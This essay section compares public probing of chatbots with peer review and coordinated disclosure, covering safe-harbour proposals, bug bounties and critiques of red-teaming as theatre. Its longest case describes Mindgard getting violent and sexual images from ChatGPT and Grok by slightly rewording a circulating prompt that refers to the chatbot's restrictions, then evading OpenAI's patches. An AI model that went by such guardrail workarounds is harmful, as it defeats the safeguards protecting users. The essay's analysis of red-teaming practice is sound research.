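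Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues come closer to making the whole argument in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They list weaknesses that outsiders found in released models, including attacks that used persuasion or little-used languages, and argue that such research helps companies' own teams address flaws before they cause major harm. They, too, compare this work to computer security.

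The journal Nature wants peer review for AI, by which it means ordinary peer review rather than public probing. Its editorial *Bring us your LLMs* appeared in September 2025, when the journal published a paper on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI model revealed in landmark paper* reports that R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to reviewers' comments, the DeepSeek team toned down descriptions that made the model sound human and said more about its training data and safety.

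The reviewers improved the paper, but they couldn't have delayed the model, because DeepSeek had already released it in January. In the verse experiment from the same year, DeepSeek's models did worse than any other developer's. The reviewers aren't at fault for that, since their job was to assess the paper's claims. Peer review mostly improves the description of a system. Public probing, when it works, leads to changes in the system itself, though the description may stay the same.

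None of these works likens public probing to peer review, so the comparison can't borrow their authority.

### Independence and criticism

Peer review's independence carries over fairly well to public probing, because someone who tests ChatGPT uninvited owes OpenAI nothing. Ahmad and colleagues list independent assessment among OpenAI's four goals for external red-teaming, but OpenAI chooses those testers, whereas a journal's editor, not the author, chooses the referees. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees makes it easier to get into the company's access programmes.

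A referee gains little from writing a harsh review, but uninvited testers can benefit from reporting a chatbot's failures. A hobbyist can gain an audience, and a security company can gain customers.

Public probing also subjects work to outside criticism, as peer review does. Computing's *The social engineering of the self* describes an event shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, where students and specialists tried to defeat the guardrails of Meta's Llama 2. The Royal Society and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised it to find behaviour that developers had not anticipated. Developers have used such findings since the months after ChatGPT's release, when a few prolific testers' posts became a reference collection of jailbreaks.

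A referee reads the whole paper and may report that it is sound, but public testers rarely publish that they tried for a week and found nothing. A chatbot with no published failures may therefore be robust, or people may not have tested it very hard.

### Standards, referees and an editor

Referees work to the standards of their field, which are often loose, but red-teamers have far fewer shared standards to apply. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which proposes a model for public red-teaming, acknowledges that the practice lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. *Red Teaming for Gen AI Harms*, by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, found no clear consensus on how to do it, what skills it takes or what should follow from it. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* says people sometimes use the term to imply that some aspect of a model's performance has been measured, which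 red-teaming may not do.

Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'* quotes a report from the hacker convention DEF CON as saying that public red-teaming "is not possible", because the documentation of what models are supposed to do is fragmented and the evaluations in it are inadequate. This is a serious objection, because a tester can't show that a chatbot did the wrong thing with a tasteless joke if nobody has said what it should do.

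This objection is also less serious than it used to be, at least for the largest developers. OpenAI's rulebook and Anthropic's constitution are now many pages long, and a tester can point to the rule that a reply broke. People can still argue about how the rules apply to humour, but journals' standards are open to argument too. Formal review evidently did not settle how to judge a large model presented as a scientific achievement, since *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* asked what standards should apply after Nature had published the DeepSeek paper.

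Public probing doesn't select for expertise as peer review does, since anyone with an account can take part. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argues that red-teamers need enough experience with advanced models to exercise calibrated judgment. How much expertise matters depends on the failure. It takes an expert to tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, but people without expertise can notice a racist punchline, and those it targets may judge it better than a security engineer would. The students who found biased replies in Penn State's contest had no special method.

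A bigger problem is that public probing has no editor. A journal editor can refuse to publish a paper until its authors deal with the criticism. Public testers start work when the product is already on sale, so they can only threaten embarrassment. That may work for a shocking picture, but it probably works less well for a dull failure that affects few people. In this respect, public probing is closer to the criticism a paper receives after publication, in letters and failed replications, which authors can often ignore.

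Testing before release can fill part of the gap, as it did when OpenAI strengthened DALL-E's block on sexual images. But the developer then both builds the system and decides whether it is ready to release, whereas peer review splits those roles between an author and an editor.

A speaker in a transcript published by PDIS, a Taiwanese government office, proposed that leading AI companies test each other's public releases, with state institutes in Taiwan, the US and the UK as intermediaries. This comes closer to peer review than public probing does, because the critics would be peers and someone other than the developer would organise the review. The companies would be judging their competitors' products, just as scientists review their rivals' work. The institutes would need the power to delay a release to do everything a journal editor does.

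### Checking a chatbot that has changed

Critics of a published paper can all examine the same text, but a commercial chatbot may change from one day to the next. Longpre and colleagues say that rigorous research needs continual access to a static version of a model, which companies rarely provide. When Gaumond repeated her tests after a month and got different answers, she had no way to check whether OpenAI had changed anything.

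This objection applies only partly to open-weight models, because anyone can still download the version of Gemma that gave unsafe answers to half the jokes and run the test again. For OpenAI's own models, *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes turning red-teamers' findings into automated tests, which the company can repeat on later versions.

This is useful to OpenAI and much less useful to anyone else as long as the company keeps the tests private. A developer might also train a model to pass the old questions without fixing the weakness behind them.

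Outsiders can repeat their own tests and compare the results, as long as they count them. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) mentions that SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 relevant prompts, and for 29 of 43 in a second round five days later. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, a gap of about 1.6 standard errors, so the improvement could be chance. Though inconclusive, these counts are more informative than a pair of screenshots.

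Proving that a fix works takes more patience than most testers have. Suppose that a jailbreak still succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance of n refusals in a row is

(1 − p)^n.

If a jailbreak works 1% of the time, a tester would need to try it about 300 times before the chance of seeing only refusals fell below 5%. Ten refusals are weak evidence that the problem is solved, since a jailbreak that works 10% of the time would still fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

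### Publishing a method that works

Publishing a working jailbreak can help people attack a chatbot, whereas a referee who points out an error in a paper doesn't help anyone make it. Testers can publish the result and withhold the method, as the GAO did after its covert tests. But then other people can't check the finding, because they would need the same details an attacker would use.

Keeping a prompt secret may protect little once thousands of people have shared it, but that argument is a poor excuse for publishing a new one.

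Harmless targets might ease the problem. A developer could declare some innocuous subject off limits, guard it as carefully as weapons information, and invite the public to publish any way past the block. This would be informative only if getting past the block on the harmless subject predicted getting past it on dangerous ones, and the same doubt applies to Gaumond and Wittes' use of hateful stories as a stand-in. The developer could also cheat by adding a filter for that one subject.

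### Coordinated disclosure

Computer security has a more established practice, called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, gives it time to prepare a fix and then publishes. The CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for software flaws at Carnegie Mellon University, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90. Bug bounties add a payment for reports that follow the rules.

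Coordinated disclosure is a better model for probing chatbots than peer review. Unlike public probing, it gives the critic some of an editor's leverage, because the maker knows that silence will not stop publication after the deadline. Delaying publication also shortens the time in which attackers know about the flaw and users have no protection.

Even so, the comparison is imperfect. A software flaw is usually in particular lines of code, and once the developer has replaced them, anyone can check that the old attack fails. A jailbreak, by contrast, exploits a tendency the model acquired in training, so the developer can block the reported wording within a day and still leave the model vulnerable to many variations. OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from the bug bounty it started in 2023 for roughly this reason, saying that safety problems in a model were not discrete bugs that it could fix directly.

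A deadline can therefore make a company respond, but it can't produce a fix that nobody has found. The same attack may also work on several companies' models. A tester who tells only one company leaves the others exposed, and their safety teams may first learn of the attack when it is published.

### Mindgard and the violent images

The best-documented recent test of these arrangements involves Mindgard, a British company that sells AI security testing. It had already reported one weakness in ChatGPT's image generation. According to Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), the company discovered on 1 January that ChatGPT could produce sexualised images of invented and real people, told OpenAI on 28 January and published on 19 February. Malwarebytes reports that OpenAI announced a fix, but that Mindgard still got worrying results after slightly changing the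 prompt.

OpenAI released a new image tool on 21 April. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) says the tool's main safeguards have the same foundations as the previous version's, with additions. One layer is meant to block harmful requests before the tool draws anything, and another checks the finished image before the user sees it.

In early May, Mindgard tested a prompt circulating online. TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026), which retells a BBC investigation, says the prompt was originally meant to be funny. After Mindgard changed a word or two, ChatGPT produced pictures of people with terrible injuries or in captivity, and of apparent sexual violence. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images*, the BBC reviewed examples, and the people in them were invented adults.

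Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder and a professor at Lancaster University, said he was most concerned that the prompt had not specified such content. He called it a "perfectly innocent-looking instruction". Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* reports that the prompt named no violent or sexual subject but did refer to the chatbot's restrictions. That reference makes the prompt look a little less innocent, and an ordinary user would be unlikely to type it by accident.

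The case is also weak evidence about playful framing. The prompt began as a joke, but no published test compares it with a serious version, so the humour may have had no effect.

IBTimes UK reports that Mindgard told OpenAI about the problem in May and received an automated message. The researchers believe OpenAI later tried to block the prompt, and say they got round the block with minor changes. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had investigated "this trend" and added safeguards against "this type of prompt". Mindgard replied that small changes still produced disturbing images. On 14 July it said it was still waiting for a satisfactory fix, and guessed that OpenAI had added a simple classifier without changing the model's underlying tendency.

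The accounts differ on when OpenAI responded. Malwarebytes says that Mindgard's post appeared on 22 June and that OpenAI answered the BBC afterwards, but TechCentral.ie had already reported the new safeguards on 19 June, so OpenAI had responded by then.

This history supports a modest version of the claim that publicity forces correction. OpenAI sent an automated reply to a private report, but after a question from the BBC it made a public statement and, it says, added new protection. Perhaps OpenAI had been working on the problem since May and the BBC's question only prompted it to say so. If the question did make the difference, the company acted because of the prospect of publication, which is also how a disclosure deadline works.

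It is harder to say whether the product got safer, because neither company has published how often the prompt worked before and after the fix. If the success rate fell from 90% to 2%, Mindgard could truthfully say that the flaw remained, and OpenAI that it had strengthened its safeguards. Mindgard gave the reporters a newly generated picture to show that an older problem, nude images of real people, also persisted, but one picture isn't enough to tell whether a fix is useless or good.

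Mindgard then found that the same prompt worked on Grok. It reported this to SpaceXAI on 12 June, received another automated reply, and published on 14 July. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Mindgard supplied a video of the jailbreak working the previous weekend, but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios used the prompt. Mindgard answered that repeated attempts could eventually succeed. That is plausible, given how much chatbots' replies vary, but unless Mindgard specifies a number of attempts, no number of refusals could disprove it.

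Mindgard did not wait long by the standards of software security. It published 22 days after telling OpenAI about the first flaw and 32 days after telling SpaceXAI about Grok. It also had a commercial reason to publish. Its post about the images recommends independent red-teaming, which it sells, and invites companies with an AI product to get in touch. This explains some of the headlines, but it doesn't make the finding false, since the BBC saw the pictures.

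Outsiders were still getting past the same kinds of guardrail in October, when gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026) reported that security researchers had found a fairly consistent way to get nude images from recent OpenAI and Google models. It does not say that they used Mindgard's method. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told the BBC that improved protections often lead people to design new ways round them. She also argues for more public testing, so she evidently doesn't think this makes the effort pointless.

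### Safe harbour

People who do this testing often break the product's rules. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that leading companies' terms of service prohibited outsiders from testing for most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. In 2026, according to IBTimes UK, OpenAI's policies still forbade attempts to bypass its safety systems, and a literal reading of that rule covers what Mindgard did.

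Longpre and colleagues propose two protections. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting what they find. A technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue is of little use to someone who can no longer log in. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* notes that access matters more in research on chatbots than in research on social media, because chatbots' output isn't public and users need an account to see it. Longpre and colleagues also make the case for these protections in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which invited people to sign an open letter.

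Fear of losing access may also affect what researchers study. Longpre and colleagues suggest that some choose milder attacks over more offensive or dangerous ones, or text over images. If so, the published evidence on jailbreaks, including playful ones, may lean toward subjects that were safe to test.

A developer's main difficulty is that a harmful request looks the same whoever sends it. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers in advance, or companies could give suspended researchers a transparent appeal. Vouching is quicker for the researcher but excludes people such as the cannabis farm's inventory worker, who had no institution behind him in this field. Anyone can appeal, but the tester stays locked out until the appeal is decided. A company could reasonably offer both.

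Neither protection obliges a company to read the report. Mindgard's experience in another case suggests that companies' responses vary considerably. In March 2026 CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ten chatbots with questions about planning violence, and only Claude and Snapchat's chatbot passed. Mindgard's *Ten of Ten AI Chatbots Give School Shooting Planning Advice* says that its researchers then got harmful guidance from those two as well. By its account, Snap replied quickly with a clear position, while Anthropic's process never addressed the substance of the report. This is only Mindgard's side of the story, and Mindgard has a commercial interest in it.

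### Flaw reports and official recognition

In 2025 Longpre and another group of colleagues proposed a remedy for this in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Testers would submit flaws on a standard form, developers would run disclosure programmes that cover much more than conventional security bugs, and a shared system would send each report to every company the flaw might affect. Such a system would be useful for Mindgard's prompt, which worked on at least two companies' products.

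A standard form would do the most good if testers had to include numbers. If Mindgard and OpenAI had both stated which version they tested, how many attempts they made and how many succeeded, their disagreement over the fix would have been easy to settle. Agreed categories would also help with jokes. Testers should have to say which rule the reply broke and what happened when they made the request plainly.

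Developers have adopted parts of this. In 2024 Anthropic began offering selected testers up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks, a year after OpenAI's bounty programme had excluded jailbreaks. Anthropic's programme covers only the most serious failures, so a tester would earn nothing for getting a chatbot to write a hateful fairy tale.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the clearest adoption of safe harbour. The code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Its safety chapter commits companies not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as following the company's disclosure policy. This is very close to what Longpre and colleagues asked for. But the chapter concerns systemic risks such as help with weapons, so it offers little protection to someone testing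 whether a chatbot will tell bigoted jokes.

American law has changed less. The Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, but that guidance was written for hacking and does not bind companies. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI safety research from the law against breaking digital locks. It reasoned that researchers' problems came mostly from the companies that control the platforms. Longpre and colleagues addressed their proposal to companies for the same reason.

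Governments have been more willing to recognise public testing when they organise it themselves. Singapore held its contest in English and regional languages in January 2026, and the US government's CAISI has argued for large contests. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* nevertheless found few attempts at public red-teaming, despite broad support for it. An official contest also protects only its entrants, and only while it runs, so a tester who finds a flaw the following week is back under the ordinary terms of service.

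### Security theatre

Some critics think this activity may reassure people more than it protects them. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), by Michael Feffer and colleagues, examined publicly documented red-teaming exercises and the research literature. The exercises differed in their purpose, what they tested, who did the testing, what resources the testers had, and what happened to the results. Feffer and colleagues ask whether red-teaming is "the stuff of policy" or "the stuff of vibes". They accept that it can be valuable, but conclude that presenting it as an answer to every risk verges on security theatre, meaning measures that look protective but do little.

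They relied on companies' public disclosures and acknowledge that companies may do more in private. That caveat is fair, but it doesn't help the public decide whether to trust a chatbot.

Two Tech Policy Press articles raise the same concern. *Red Teaming AI* warns that without concrete methods, transparency and independence, red-teaming could become "a mere rubber stamp" for the industry's products. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* asks who decides what counts as evidence and how the findings affect decisions, or whether the testing mainly satisfies "accountability rituals".

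Public probing is harder to dismiss as a rubber stamp, since most people who do it are trying to embarrass the company. But it can still become a performance in which a tester publishes an alarming screenshot, the company announces a new safeguard, the tester announces a way past it, and nobody measures whether the failure has become rarer. Much of the public record of the Mindgard case looks like this.

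The charge of theatre doesn't fit every exercise. Testing of DALL-E led OpenAI to change the product before release. An exercise can be judged by which results would have delayed a release or changed the product, and whether the company said so beforehand. Peer review has a clear consequence of this kind, since journal editors reject papers, but few developers have told the public as plainly which results would make them delay or change a chatbot.
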